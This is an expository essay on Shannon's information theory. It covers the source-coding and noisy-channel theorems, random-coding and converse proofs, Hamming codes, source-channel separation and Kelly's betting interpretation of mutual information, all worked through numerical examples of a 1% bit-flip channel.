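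At 1,000 flips per block, this code needs under 82 digits on average, while the fixed-length code needed 133 and still failed occasionally. The variable-length code needs fewer because it can use short strings for runs with few heads and longer ones for runs with many, while the fixed-length code gives every run a string long enough for a run with many heads.

The same approach works when symbols depend on earlier ones, as in English. H is then the average uncertainty about the next symbol, given what came before. Shannon proved that Theorem 3 still holds if the source is statistically uniform, so that every long message shows the same frequencies; mixtures of different sources need separate treatment. He also showed that the entropy of a block divided by its length never increases as the block grows, and that it approaches H. He estimated, from patterns up to about eight letters long, that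 English has about half the entropy it would have if its letters were equally likely and independent. A good enough code could therefore shorten ordinary text by about half.

### What the theorem rules out

Every uniquely decodable code for the four-letter source averages at least 1.75 digits per letter, and the code in the table above achieves that average. The 1.54 bits that Rényi's formula gives for this source is therefore not its limit of compression. For the biased coin, twice the probability that two flips differ is not the limit either. It is about 0.04, so 1,000 flips would take an average of 40 digits, about half the number that the theorem requires.

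A code can get below the entropy if it does not have to obey the prefix rule. Kontoyiannis and Verdú point out that a compressed file as a whole often does not have to, because the decoder knows where the file begins and ends. The best code then gives the shortest strings to the most probable messages, starting with the empty string. For a single letter from our source, it could represent A by the empty string, B by 0, C by 1 and D by 00. The average is 0.625 digits, far below both 1.75 and 1.54.

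This code cannot send several letters one after another, because 00 could mean D or BB. It saves digits by using the length of the string as part of the message, and something outside the string has to mark its end. Applied once to a whole file, the trick gains little. *Single-shot lossy compression* (2026) gives bounds for such codes: if the whole file has entropy H, the shortest possible average length is at most H and at least

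H − log₂(H + 1) − log₂ e.

For a file of 1,000 letters, the entropy is 1,750 bits and the bound allows an average length about 12 digits below that, so the average must be at least 1.737 digits per letter. The bound is above 1.54 digits per letter for every file of 36 letters or more, and it approaches 1.75 as the file grows.

### The cost of a wrong model

A designer has to know the probabilities to choose the best lengths. Suppose the designer believes that the symbols have probabilities q when the true probabilities are p. The codewords will then have lengths near log₂(1/q), but the symbols will occur with frequencies p. The average length is

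Σ p log₂(1/q) = Σ p log₂(1/p) + Σ p log₂(p/q) = H(p) + D(p‖q).

The last term, D(p‖q) = Σ p log₂(p/q), is the relative entropy of p with respect to q. It is the number of digits per symbol wasted by using the wrong model. The tangent-line inequality used above shows that it is never negative and is zero only if the model is correct. As before, rounding adds less than 1/N of a digit per symbol when the code works on blocks of N symbols.

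For the four-letter source, suppose the designer gets the frequencies backwards and assigns 1/8 to A, 1/8 to B, 1/4 to C and 1/2 to D. The codewords have lengths 3, 3, 2 and 1, and the average rises to

½ × 3 + ¼ × 3 + ⅛ × 2 + ⅛ × 1 = 2.625 digits per letter.

The waste is 0.875 digits, which matches the formula for D. The code is now worse than giving every letter two digits, which wastes only 0.25.

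Small errors in the assumed probabilities usually waste few digits. Assuming that the biased coin shows heads 2% of the time, instead of 1%, wastes about 4.5 digits per 1,000 flips. Assuming 0.1% wastes about 20. Assuming that the coin is fair wastes 919, which is all that compression could have saved. If a model assigns probability zero to something that does happen, the relative entropy is infinite, because no codeword of finite length corresponds to a probability of zero.

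Csiszár and Körner arrive at relative entropy through hypothesis testing. A statistician sees k independent symbols and must decide whether they came from p or from q. The test must accept p with at least some fixed probability, such as 95%, when p is true. Under that constraint, the smallest possible probability of accepting p when q is true falls roughly as 2^(−kD(p‖q)). Csiszár and Körner write that relative entropy has "no immediate coding interpretation". In compression it appears as the difference between the average length obtained with the wrong model and the average length possible with the right one, not as the shortest average length of any code for the source.

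## The noisy-channel theorem: capacity as the limit of reliable transmission

Shannon's line carries 1,000 binary digits a second and flips 1% of them. Subtracting the expected errors gives a rate of 990 bits a second, while subtracting the equivocation gives 919. The example of the useless line is evidence against 990, but it does not prove that 919 is correct. Shannon supported the lower figure with theorems about what a receiver can recover.

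### What an observer would have to add

In Theorem 10, Shannon imagined an observer who sees both what the sender transmits and what the receiver gets. The observer sends data over a separate correction channel to help the receiver repair the errors. The receiver can correct all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors if the correction channel's capacity equals the equivocation, but not if it is smaller.

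On the 1% line, the observer need only report which digits the noise flipped. By the source-coding theorem, a compressor can reduce that report to 81 bits a second, the equivocation, but no further. Ten bits a second, which would be enough if 990 were the right figure, are too few because they can give the position of only one error among 1,000 digits, and the line makes about ten. On the useless line, the report takes 1,000 bits a second, as many as resending the message.

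The general proof counts the inputs that could plausibly have produced a given output. For a long output of N symbols, there are about 2^(N·H(X|Y)) of them, by the law of large numbers. The observer can number these inputs and send the number of the right one, which takes about N·H(X|Y) binary digits. Conversely, correction data with entropy H(Z) cannot remove more than H(Z) bits of uncertainty. If the correction channel on the 1% line carried only 60 bits a second, the receiver would be left with at least 21 bits a second of uncertainty.

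Shannon thought this theorem justified equivocation as "the unique appropriate measure" of the missing information. But an ordinary receiver has no observer to help. The sender has to build any correction data into the signal without knowing which digits the noise will flip, and the noise damages those data too. Proving that 919 bits a second can get through under these conditions requires another theorem.

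### Why a definite capacity was surprising

The obvious protection against noise is repetition with a majority vote. On the 1% channel, it gives these results:

| Copies of each digit | Rate | Chance that a message digit is wrong | Wrong digits expected per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0.03% | 298 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 7 | 1/7 | 0.00003% | 0.3 |
| 9 | 1/9 | 0.000001% | 0.01 |

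Each extra pair of copies makes errors about 30 times rarer but lowers the transmission rate. No fixed number of copies is enough for messages of every length. Five copies leave about ten errors in a message of a million digits and about a hundred in a message of ten million. For longer and longer messages to arrive intact, the sender has to keep adding copies, which drives the transmission rate to zero.

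Shannon wrote that it is "by no means true" that every method needs redundancy to grow without limit as the error probability approaches zero, though he acknowledged that one would expect this. If it were true, he added, a channel would not have a definite capacity, only a different capacity for each tolerated frequency of errors. Pinkard and Waller describe the theorem as proof of something "previously thought impossible." Robert Fano later said that nobody had ever thought of making the chance of error as small as one wished.

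Theorem 11 concerns a source with an entropy of H bits per second and a channel with a capacity of C bits per second. If H is at most C, some code transmits the source's output with as low an error rate as desired. If H is greater than C, some code brings the equivocation as close as desired to H − C, but no code brings it lower. Shannon called these results "the main justification for the definition of C."

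On the 1% line, a sender can therefore transmit up to 525 letters a second from the four-letter source, compared with 571 if the line made no errors. One way to do this is to compress the letters first and then add redundancy against the noise. A message's original redundancy gives some protection. Shannon noted that a reader can reconstruct English text with a sizable fraction of the letters wrong. But this redundancy is not usually of the kind that best protects the message on a particular channel, so the sender replaces it. Pinkard and Waller explain that handling compression and protection separately loses nothing in the limit of long blocks. The proof can therefore assume that the source has already been compressed and that all messages are equally likely.

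### Codes chosen at random

Shannon proved that good codes exist without constructing one. He averaged the frequency of errors over all the ways of assigning messages to likely channel inputs and showed that this average can be very small. Preskill works through the argument for a channel that flips binary digits.

A code with block length n and rate R needs 2^(nR) codewords. Each codeword is generated by flipping a fair coin n times, and both the sender and the receiver have the complete list. To send message number 37, the sender transmits the 37th codeword. The receiver looks for codewords that differ from the output in at most a set number of places, slightly more than the number of bits the channel flips on average. If exactly one codeword qualifies, the receiver accepts it.

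This procedure fails if the noise flips more digits than the receiver allowed for. It can also fail if another codeword happens to lie close to the output. Suppose the blocks are 1,000 digits long and the receiver allows for 19 flips. The 1% channel makes more than 19 flips in only 0.33% of blocks. Of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, about 2^132.4 lie within 19 places of the output. Every other codeword is a random string, so it has a probability of 2^(132.4−1000) = 2^−867.6 of being one of them. At a rate of 0.85 there are 2⁸⁵⁰ codewords, and the chance that any wrong one lies close to the output is at most

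2^(850−867.6) = 2^−17.6, or about 1 in 200,000.

The average code therefore gets at least 99.66% of blocks right at a rate of 0.85. Sending each of the same 850 message digits three times would take 2,550 channel digits instead of 1,000, and at least one message digit would be wrong 22% of the time.

Longer blocks allow higher rates:

| Block length | Flips allowed for | Rate | Chance of more flips | Chance of a wrong codeword nearby, at most |
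|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.65 | 0.34% | 0.012% |
| 1,000 | 19 | 0.85 | 0.33% | 0.0005% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,300 | 0.917 | 0.13% | 2^−224 |

The rate rises with block length because the number of flips becomes more predictable relative to its average. With 100 digits, the receiver has to allow for up to four times the average number of flips, but with a million, it only has to allow for 3% more than the average.

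In general, the strings close enough to the output number about 2^(n(H+δ)), where H is the entropy of the noise, 0.081 bits per digit here, and δ covers the receiver's extra allowance. The chance that a wrong codeword is among them is at most

2^(nR) × 2^(n(H+δ)) / 2ⁿ = 2^(−n(1−H−δ−R)).

The capacity C of this channel is 1 − H. If R is below C, the receiver can choose δ smaller than C − R, and the chance that a wrong codeword is nearby then goes to zero as n grows. The chance of too many flips also goes to zero, by the law of large numbers.

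### From the average to a particular code

An average cannot be smaller than every number in it, so at least one code has an error probability no higher than the average. Most codes are nearly as good. In the example with 1,000 digits, the average is at most 0.34%, so at most a tenth of the codes can fail on more than 3.4% of blocks. Shannon observed that almost all codes are arbitrarily close to the ideal when the blocks are long enough.

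The calculation also averages over messages, so a good code could still have some bad codewords. Preskill removes them by discarding the worse half of the codewords. If the average error probability over the codewords is ε, at most half can have an error probability of 2ε or more, so all those that remain have less than 2ε. Discarding codewords doesn't make the remaining ones less reliable, because each now has fewer others near it. Halving the number of codewords removes one message bit per block, so the code with 850 message bits keeps 849, and every message is decoded correctly at least 99.3% of the time.

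The proof doesn't identify a good code. Shannon conceded that following his method is generally impractical, and nobody could store a list of 2⁸⁵⁰ random codewords. Researchers took decades to find practical codes that come close to capacity.

### Where mutual information enters

Noise affects 0 and 1 equally in the 1% channel, so fair coin flips are the best way to choose its codewords. Other channels can need unequal probabilities, as in Shannon's example with three symbols, A, B and C. Noise never affects A, but it turns B into C, or C into B, with probability q. If q is ½, the receiver cannot tell B from C, and the two act as a single symbol. The capacity is then 1 bit per symbol, and the best codes use A half the time. Using all three symbols equally often would convey about 8% less information. If q is 1%, the capacity is 1.53 bits per symbol, and the best codes use A about 35% of the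 time, slightly more than B or C, because noise never affects it.

The proof for such channels uses the same count. If the sender chooses symbols with given probabilities, there are about 2^(nH(X)) likely inputs of length n, and about 2^(nH(X|Y)) of them could plausibly have caused a particular output. An unrelated codeword is therefore among the plausible causes with a probability of about

2^(nH(X|Y)) / 2^(nH(X)) = 2^(−nI(X;Y)).

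With 2^(nR) codewords, the chance that at least one wrong codeword is a plausible cause of the output is at most about 2^(−n(I−R)), where I is the mutual information between input and output. This chance goes to zero as n grows if R is below I, so choosing the input probabilities that maximize I gives reliable codes at every rate below capacity. Preskill makes the estimate precise by counting pairs of inputs and outputs that are typical together. He bounds the chance that a given unrelated codeword is a plausible cause by 2^(−n(I−3δ)), where δ can be as small as desired.

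In this proof, mutual information measures how far the output narrows down the possible inputs. For a million fair digits sent over the 1% channel, the output reduces the number of plausible inputs from 2^1,000,000 to fewer than 2^83,000. Decoding requires this narrowing because the receiver succeeds when only one codeword is left among the plausible inputs.

Pinkard and Waller give another explanation of why long blocks help. Some symbols on a channel may be much noisier than others, but the vast majority of long codewords contain noisy and quiet symbols in nearly the same proportions, so noise affects them nearly equally. As codewords get longer, the likely outputs of each of these codewords make up a smaller fraction of all the likely outputs.

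### Why no code can beat capacity

On the 1% channel, a codeword of a million digits has about 2^81,000 likely outputs, out of 2^1,000,000 possible outputs. The receiver can distinguish the codewords reliably only if their sets of likely outputs barely overlap, so this rough count suggests an upper limit of about 2^919,000 codewords.

Shannon's own proof uses equivocation, the receiver's remaining uncertainty about what was sent. Suppose a code could transmit a source with entropy C + a with an equivocation of only a − ε, where ε > 0. The mutual information between input and output would then be C + ε, which is impossible because C is by definition the largest possible mutual information. The equivocation must therefore be at least a, the amount by which the source's entropy exceeds capacity.

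Two schemes with the same equivocation can produce different numbers of errors. If a sender transmits 1,000 fair digits a second over the 1% line without coding, the equivocation is 81 bits a second and about ten digits a second arrive wrong. If the sender instead protects 919 of the digits with a nearly ideal code and drops the other 81, the equivocation is again about 81 bits a second, but the receiver has to guess the missing digits and gets about 40 of them wrong.

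A limit on errors needs a further step, since Shannon's argument stopped at equivocation and others completed the proofs; according to Yan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Information Theory and Formal Verification*, Affeldt, Hagiwara and Senizergues have since formalized his coding theorems for computer checking. The usual tool is Fano's inequality. Suppose the receiver guesses which of M messages the sender chose and is wrong with probability Pₑ. An observer could supply the missing information in two steps:

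1. Report whether the guess is right. This takes h(Pₑ) bits on average, where h(Pₑ) is the entropy of a coin that shows heads with probability Pₑ. It is never more than 1 bit.
2. If the guess is wrong, name the right message among the other M − 1. This takes at most log₂(M − 1) bits and is necessary with probability Pₑ.

The uncertainty that remains after the receiver has seen the output cannot exceed this total:

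H(message | output) ≤ h(Pₑ) + Pₑ log₂(M − 1).

Weissman, Alkan and colleagues (2015) prove the inequality in *EE376A Information Theory Lecture 12* by introducing a variable that records whether the guess is wrong, which corresponds to the observer's first report. The inequality implies that a code with very few errors must also have a small equivocation per symbol.

A code with block length n and rate R has 2^(nR) messages, whose entropy is nR bits if they are equally likely. The channel can convey at most nC of these bits. Because the noise acts on each symbol independently, the uncertainty it adds to the whole output is the sum of the uncertainties it adds to each symbol. By subadditivity, the entropy of the whole output is at most the sum of the entropies of its symbols. The mutual information for the block is therefore at most the sum over its symbols, each of which contributes at most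 C, so a formula for one use of the channel can set the limit for codes of any length.

At least nR − nC bits of uncertainty remain, and Fano's inequality allows no more than 1 + Pₑ nR. Rearranging gives

Pₑ ≥ 1 − C/R − 1/(nR).

If R is greater than C, the right side stays above zero however long the blocks are. At a rate of 0.95 on the 1% channel, for example, every code with 1,000-digit blocks fails on at least 3.1% of the blocks. This completes the converse, so errors can be made arbitrarily rare at any rate below capacity but at no rate above it.

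### The strong converse

Fano's inequality greatly understates how often codes fail above capacity. Sending digits unprotected, for example, is a code with a rate of 1. For blocks of 1,000 digits on the 1% channel, the inequality implies that at least 8% of blocks contain an error, while the true figure is 99.996%. The inequality also does not rule out a code that runs slightly above capacity and loses only, say, one block in ten.

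The strong converse rules this out. At every rate above capacity, the error probability of even the best code approaches 1 as blocks grow. Shannon stated a result of this kind as Theorem 12. Let N(T, q) be the largest number of signals of duration T that a sender can use if the receiver may misidentify them with a probability of at most q. Then

log₂ N(T, q)/T → C as T grows, for every q strictly between 0 and 1.

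This corresponds to Theorem 4 for compression, where the limit does not depend on the share of messages that the code must preserve. Both results have an exception when no errors are allowed. On the 1% channel, any string can turn into any other, so a code that must never fail can use only one signal.

Joudeh and Tan (2026), in *On the Tightness of Omura's Strong Converse Exponent*, credit Wolfowitz with the first proof of the strong converse. Arimoto later showed that the probability of success above capacity falls at least exponentially with block length. At a rate of 0.95 on the 1% channel, his bound on this probability is about 2^(−0.00167n). The two bounds on failure compare as follows:

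| Block length | Blocks that must fail, by Fano's inequality | Blocks that must fail, by Arimoto's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.1% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 3.2% | 99.999% |

The number 0.00167 comes from the chance of unusually light noise. A channel that flips 0.56% of digits has a capacity of 0.95, so a code with a rate of 0.95 can work when the 1% channel happens to flip that few. The probability of this falls roughly as 2^(−nD), where D = 0.00167 is the relative entropy of a 0.56% flip probability with respect to a 1% flip probability. Omura used this kind of reasoning to estimate how often codes can succeed above capacity. Joudeh and Tan prove that the estimate gives the exact exponent up to a threshold rate, and at every possible rate for channels like this one. For most channels, it underestimates the chance of success at the highest rates, though an earlier proof had suggested otherwise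 because of an error.

The strong converse also makes it risky to underestimate the noise. A slightly wrong model wastes only a few digits in compression, but a channel code designed for the wrong noise level may fail almost completely, which engineers call the cliff effect. If the channel flips 2% of digits instead of 1%, its capacity is only 0.859, below the 0.917 rate of the random code with a million digits per block. By Arimoto's bound, no code with that rate and block length could then succeed with a probability above 2^−4,000, even if its designer knew the true noise level.

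### A code that reaches capacity exactly

Random coding approaches capacity only as blocks become long. Shannon ended his discussion of noisy channels with an example in which a short code reaches capacity without error. He called the example somewhat unrealistic, because the noise flips either one digit or none in every block of seven binary digits, with all eight possibilities equally likely.

The eight possibilities amount to log₂ 8 = 3 bits of noise per block. Seven digits have an entropy of at most 7 bits, so the capacity is (7 − 3)/7 = 4/7 of a bit per digit. To reach this capacity, a code must carry four message digits in each block and use the other three to correct every error.

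Shannon described such a code, which he had found by a method due to Richard Hamming. Digits 3, 5, 6 and 7 carry the message. The sender sets the remaining three so that each of these sums is even:

- α = digit 4 + digit 5 + digit 6 + digit 7
- β = digit 2 + digit 3 + digit 6 + digit 7
- γ = digit 1 + digit 3 + digit 5 + digit 7

The receiver recalculates the sums, writing 0 for even and 1 for odd. The results, in the order α, β, γ, form a binary number that gives the position of the wrong digit, or 000 if the block is correct.

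Suppose the message is 1011. Digits 3, 5, 6 and 7 are then 1, 0, 1 and 1. To make the sums even, digit 4 must be 0, digit 2 must be 1 and digit 1 must be 0, so the sender transmits 0110011. If noise flips the sixth digit, the receiver gets 0110001. The sums α, β and γ are now 1, 3 and 2. Writing 1 for an odd sum and 0 for an even one gives 110, the binary form of 6, so the receiver flips the sixth digit back and recovers the message.

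The method works because each position from 1 to 7 belongs to a different combination of sums. The sixth digit, for instance, appears in α and β but not in γ. The three results can form eight patterns, one for an error in each of the seven positions and one for no error.

The code also uses every possible output. It has 2⁴ = 16 codewords, and the noise can turn each one into any of eight strings, counting the codeword itself. These sets of eight don't overlap, so together they contain all 16 × 8 = 128 strings of seven binary digits. A seventeenth codeword would have to share outputs with the others.

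The code no longer fits the channel exactly when the channel is the 1% one, because the noise can flip any number of digits. In about 0.2% of seven-digit blocks, two or more digits are wrong and the receiver decodes the wrong message. The code's rate of 0.571 is higher than the 0.333 of triple repetition but well below the capacity of 0.919.

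## What makes the two theorems a justification

The source-coding theorem gives the lowest rate for one task and the noisy-channel theorem gives the highest rate for another, but the two have the same form:

1. One can state the task, and what counts as success, without the formula.
2. Some method comes as close as desired to a certain rate.
3. No method does better than a certain rate.
4. The two rates are the same, and the formula gives their value.

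These four conditions make up the operational test. They summarize Shannon's and Csiszár's position, though neither wrote out such a list. Shannon said that the implications of his definitions would justify them, and the theorems he then offered have the form these conditions describe. Csiszár asks for theorems that demonstrate a quantity's operational significance, which is a looser requirement because a theorem can show that a quantity is useful in a task without giving the task's exact limit. In their textbook, Csiszár and Körner call their approach "operational or pragmatic" and contrast it with starting from postulates.

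A task has only one limit, so people who agree on the task cannot end up with rival formulas. Agreeing only that a measure should have a uniqueness theorem still allows rival formulas, since Shannon's axioms lead to one formula and those of Havrda and Charvát lead to another.

### Why one bound is not enough

The four-letter source with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 shows what each half of a coding theorem contributes. Its Rényi entropies of order below 1 exceed Shannon's entropy, and those of order above 1 fall short of it:

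| Measure | Value for this source | No uniquely decodable code averages fewer digits | Some code averages no more digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartley | 2.00 | false | true |
| Rényi, order ½ | 1.87 | false | true |
| Shannon | 1.75 | true | true |
| Rényi, order 2 | 1.54 | true | false |

Only Shannon's entropy makes both the converse and the achievability statement true. Someone who had proved only the converse could also defend the Rényi entropy of order 2 or higher, and someone who had only a coding method could defend the entropy of order ½ or Hartley's measure.

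Justifying channel capacity also takes both a converse and a method. A converse alone would not have refuted the engineer who subtracts the expected errors and gets 990 bits a second, because it is true that no reliable code for the 1% channel carries more than 0.99 bits per digit. A method alone, such as the random code with a rate of 0.85, does not determine which figure from 0.85 to 1 is the capacity.

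The achievability and converse bounds usually meet only in the limit of long blocks, where they give the short formula for capacity. *Finite-Blocklength Information Theory* notes that computing the highest rate for a given block length and error probability is intractable, even for a channel whose only errors are flipped bits. Researchers instead use the achievability bound as a lower limit on that rate and the converse bound as an upper limit.

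### A common unit for sources and channels

By Shannon's Theorem 11, whether a channel can carry a source depends only on whether the source's entropy exceeds the channel's capacity. The 1% line has a capacity of 919 bits a second and the 1%-heads coin produces 0.081 bits a flip, so the line can carry up to about 11,400 flips a second. Nobody has to study that coin and that line together to work this out. *Source and Channel Coding for Correlated Sources Over Multiuser Channels* (Gündüz, Erkip and colleagues, 2008) says that these two numbers are all one needs for a single sender and a single receiver. With a hundred sources and a hundred channels, 200 numbers are therefore enough to decide all 10,000 combinations.

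This depends on the measure's scale as well as on how it ranks sources. Dividing 919 by the order-2 Rényi entropy of the four-letter source gives 597 letters a second, but the true limit is 525.

A source's entropy can be compared with a channel's capacity because a sender can compress the message first and then protect it against channel errors, and a channel code can carry the compressed digits whatever their source. Shannon compared the encoder to an electrical transformer that matches a generator to its load.

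Two separate stages can reach the limit, and no single code designed for this source and channel together can do better, which is harder to prove. Suppose such a code carries m source symbols over n uses of the channel with almost no errors. The converse of the noisy-channel theorem applies to this code too, because its proof does not assume that the encoder has two stages. The message has mH bits of uncertainty, and mH cannot exceed nC by more than a negligible amount. This result is called source-channel separation, and *Fano's Inequality and Channel Capacity in the Individual-Sequence Regime* (2026) describes it as "in a sense bad news", since it shows only that joint design gains nothing.

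Separating compression from error correction has mostly helped engineers. *Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Gündüz, Wigger and colleagues, 2024) explains that almost all modern communication systems compress data in the application and correct errors in the lower layers of the network, so the same network can carry voice, video and files.

### Where separation fails

Separation needs long blocks, which cause delay. Shannon noted that the delay lets the encoder match signal lengths to message probabilities and gives the receiver a large sample of the noise before it decides.

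When the delay is limited, a joint design usually does better. Kostina and Verdú (2012), in *Lossy joint source-channel coding in the finite blocklength regime*, give an approximation for how much capacity a sender must leave unused. If the receiver has to recover k source symbols exactly from n uses of the channel, the best joint code satisfies

nC − kH ≈ z√(nV + kW).

Here V measures how much the noise varies per channel use, W measures how much the source varies per source symbol, and z depends on the tolerated chance of failure.

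For 1,000 uses of the 1% channel with the four-letter source, the long-run limit is 525 letters. A 1% chance of failure makes z about 2.33. The standard deviation is about 21 bits for the information needed to describe the noise and about 18 bits for the information in the letters. The standard deviation of their sum is only 28 bits, because an unusually predictable message often offsets unusually heavy noise. A joint code therefore needs a margin of about 65 bits and carries about 488 letters. Separate codes need one margin for the source and another for the channel, about 100 bits in all, and carry about 468 letters.

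Sometimes the best method is to send the message uncoded. The survey by Gündüz and colleagues cites Shannon's 1959 observation about fair binary digits on a channel of this kind. If the digits are sent uncoded over the 1% channel, 1% of them arrive wrong, and no code that sends one message digit per channel digit can do better, however long its blocks. Separate coding reaches the same 1% only in the limit of infinite delay.

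Separation can also fail when several people share a channel, even with long blocks. Shannon's example was a two-way channel, devised by David Blackwell, in which two users each send a 0 or a 1 at the same moment and both receive the product. Suppose each user has a digit to send. Both digits are 1 with probability 45%, each of the two mixed cases has probability 27.5%, and the digits are never both 0. The users send their digits uncoded. A user who sends 1 receives the other's digit. A user who sends 0 always receives 0, but already knows that the other digit must be 1. So each user learns one digit per use, without error.

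Separate coding cannot match this. Each user would have to convey 0.694 bits per use, the uncertainty about one digit when the other is known. According to Gündüz and colleagues, Hekstra and Willems proved that no channel code can give both users more than 0.646 bits at the same time. The uncoded digits are correlated in a way that suits the channel, but ordinary channel codes lose this advantage because they choose codewords independently. In a better-known example from Cover, El Gamal and Salehi, with two senders and one receiver, the sources require 1.58 bits per use and separate coding supplies only 1.5.

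The rule can fail even with one sender and one receiver if the statistics of the source or channel change over time. *Source-Channel Coding and Separation for Generalized Communication Systems* (2009) reports a case in which a source is sent without errors even though its lowest compression rate is twice the channel's capacity. This can happen if the source produces the most information exactly when the channel can carry the most.

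The common unit is therefore a further result, which holds under narrower conditions than the operational test. In all these examples, the compression rate is still the limit of compression and the channel rate is still the limit for independent messages, but comparing the two rates no longer reliably shows whether the source can be sent over the channel.

### A gambler with a private wire

The coding theorems show why mutual information matters to people who design codes, but some engineers were already using it elsewhere. Designers of radar detectors, which cannot use codes, chose the design with the least equivocation. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, the Bell Labs researcher J. L. Kelly (1956) called this unjustified "without further analysis", because the quantity's significance came from a theorem about codes. He looked for a task without codes to see whether mutual information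 mattered there too.

Kelly imagined a gambler who receives the results of evenly matched baseball games over a private wire before the bookmakers hear them. The odds are even, so a winning bet of one dollar returns two. If the wire makes no errors, the gambler bets everything on each game and doubles the money every time.

Now suppose the wire is the 1% channel, so that each tip is right 99% of the time. Betting everything still maximizes the expected capital, which grows by a factor of 1.98 per bet. But a single wrong tip wipes the gambler out. Only about 1 gambler in 23,000 would have any money left after 1,000 bets, so the high average comes from a few enormous fortunes.

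Kelly instead had the gambler bet a fixed fraction f of the current capital. After W wins and L losses, the starting capital has grown by a factor of

(1 + f)^W (1 − f)^L.

In a long series, 99% of the bets win. Taking logarithms and dividing by the number of bets gives the growth rate, in doublings per bet:

G = 0.99 log₂(1 + f) + 0.01 log₂(1 − f).

Calculus puts the maximum at f = 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

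| Fraction bet | Doublings per bet | Growth after 99 wins and 1 loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 2⁵⁷ |
| 90% | 0.884 | 2⁸⁸ |
| 98% | 0.919 | 2⁹² |
| 99.9% | 0.890 | 2⁸⁹ |
| 100% | none | all capital lost |

The best rate is 0.99 log₂ 1.98 + 0.01 log₂ 0.02 = 0.919 doublings per bet, which is the capacity of a channel with a 1% error rate. A perfect wire would allow one doubling per bet. The errors reduce this rate by 0.081, which is the equivocation.

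Kelly proved the same for events with any number of outcomes. If the odds are fair, meaning that an outcome of probability p pays 1/p dollars for each dollar bet, the best growth rate is the mutual information between the event and the tip. The gambler achieves it by dividing the money among the outcomes in proportion to their probabilities given the tip. If the odds are unfair but the bookmaker takes no cut, the wire still raises the best growth rate by the mutual information. If the bookmaker takes a cut, the formulas no longer have this simple interpretation.

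The gambler's result supports mutual information more directly than it supports capacity, because the games fix the input probabilities. The growth rate equals capacity here only because evenly matched games are like fair coin flips, which are the best input for this channel. Tips about the 1%-heads coin sent over the same wire would be worth only 0.06 doublings per bet.

For the converse, Kelly showed that, with probability one, his gambler eventually gets ahead of anyone who bets a different fixed fraction, and stays ahead. He left open whether a gambler could gain by varying the fraction over time. When the games are independent, varying it cannot raise the expected growth rate above 0.919, because that is the most the next bet can add to the expected logarithm of the capital, whatever has happened so far.

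The result also depends on reinvestment. Kelly considered a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not his winnings. This gambler should bet the whole dollar, for an expected profit of 98 cents a week, and the calculation doesn't involve a logarithm. The logarithm matters when winnings are reinvested because capital then multiplies from bet to bet, so its logarithm adds up and the law of large numbers applies. The probability of a long message multiplies in the same way. The two results therefore share some mathematics, which makes their agreement less of a coincidence, but betting still gives the number a meaning that doesn't depend on codes.

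Another such task, from statistics, is telling two distributions apart. Stein's lemma states that relative entropy is the exact error exponent for this task, and Csiszár and Körner derive it from a generalization of their source-coding theorem. As in the coding theorems, the limit does not depend on the tolerated chance of error, provided it is strictly between 0 and 1. For example, a statistician might observe pairs of digits and test whether the second digit in each pair is the first one after passing through the 1% channel or is independent of it. The relative entropy between these two hypotheses is the mutual information, again 0.919 bits per pair for fair digits. A receiver who checks whether a codeword matches the output is running this test, which is why the same exponent governed false matches in the random-coding proof.

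### Is the theorem true by definition?

Shannon defined capacity as the largest mutual information, then described one part of Theorem 11 as "a simple consequence of our definition of C." A sceptic might conclude that the whole theorem is circular because Shannon defined capacity as the most information a channel can convey and then stated that a channel cannot convey more.

The charge is fair for the part of the theorem Shannon was describing, that no code can bring the equivocation below H − C, because both sides of that statement come from the same formula. But the definition of capacity mentions no codes, messages or decoding errors, so it does not imply that codes with rare errors exist at every rate below C. Nor does it imply that errors must be common above C, since proving that requires Fano's inequality.

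We could define the capacity of the 1% channel as the expected share of correct digits, 0.99, but then the channel coding theorem would be false. A rate of 0.95 would be below capacity, but by the strong converse, every code at that rate almost always fails when its blocks are long.

One can also start with the task and then derive the formula. Shannon did this for noiseless channels, defining capacity by counting the signals that fit into a given time. If N(T) is the number of allowed signals of duration T, the capacity is the limit of log₂ N(T)/T as T grows. For a telegraph with dots, dashes and two kinds of space, the capacity is 0.539 bits per unit of time, where a dot takes two units. Shannon pointed out the parallel with Theorem 12, which counts distinguishable signals on a noisy channel. If he had defined the capacity of a noisy channel by that count, nobody would have suspected circular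 reasoning, and its equality with the maximum of the mutual information would have been a discovery.

Kostina and Verdú use different notation for the operational limit and the optimized mutual information calculated for a single symbol. They explain that the two are equal when the source and channel have no memory, but that one must distinguish them because the paper's results allow for memory. If the two were equal by definition, they would be equal for every channel.

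## Channels and sources for which the formula gives the wrong limit

For a line that may be broken from the start, the mutual information per digit can exceed the highest reliable rate. Suppose the line is broken with probability ½ before the first digit is sent, and its condition never changes. A working line delivers every digit intact, while a broken one delivers fair coin flips independent of the input. Over a long block of fair digits, the mutual information is close to ½ bit per digit, the average of 1 for a working line and 0 for a broken one. But the highest reliable rate is zero, because with probability ½ no information gets through.

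Information theorists accept that this line has zero capacity. Here, and in other cases where a formula has given the wrong limit for the coding task, they have kept the task as the standard and looked for a different formula.

### Mixed sources and channels

A source can be mixed in the same way. Suppose it produces fair coin flips forever with probability 0.2, and only tails with probability 0.8. The entropy of N symbols is about 0.2N bits, plus less than one bit for the initial choice, so the entropy per symbol approaches 0.2 bits.

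A fixed-length code does not benefit from this average. The 2ᴺ possible runs of the fair coin share 20% of the probability equally, so a code that fails less than 1% of the time must preserve at least 95% of them, which takes N digits. If the code may fail 20% of the time, it only has to preserve the run of tails, which takes no digits. The limit is 1 digit per symbol for every tolerance below 20% and 0 from 20% up. Shannon's Theorem 4 gives one limit for all tolerances when the symbols are independent, but here the limit depends on the tolerance and is never 0.2.

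The proof of Theorem 4 fails for the mixed source because it relies on the law of large numbers, which does not apply here. In a long run, the information per symbol is close to 1 bit with probability 0.2 and close to 0 with probability 0.8. Hardly any run carries about the average of 0.2 bits per symbol, so there are no typical messages in the earlier sense.

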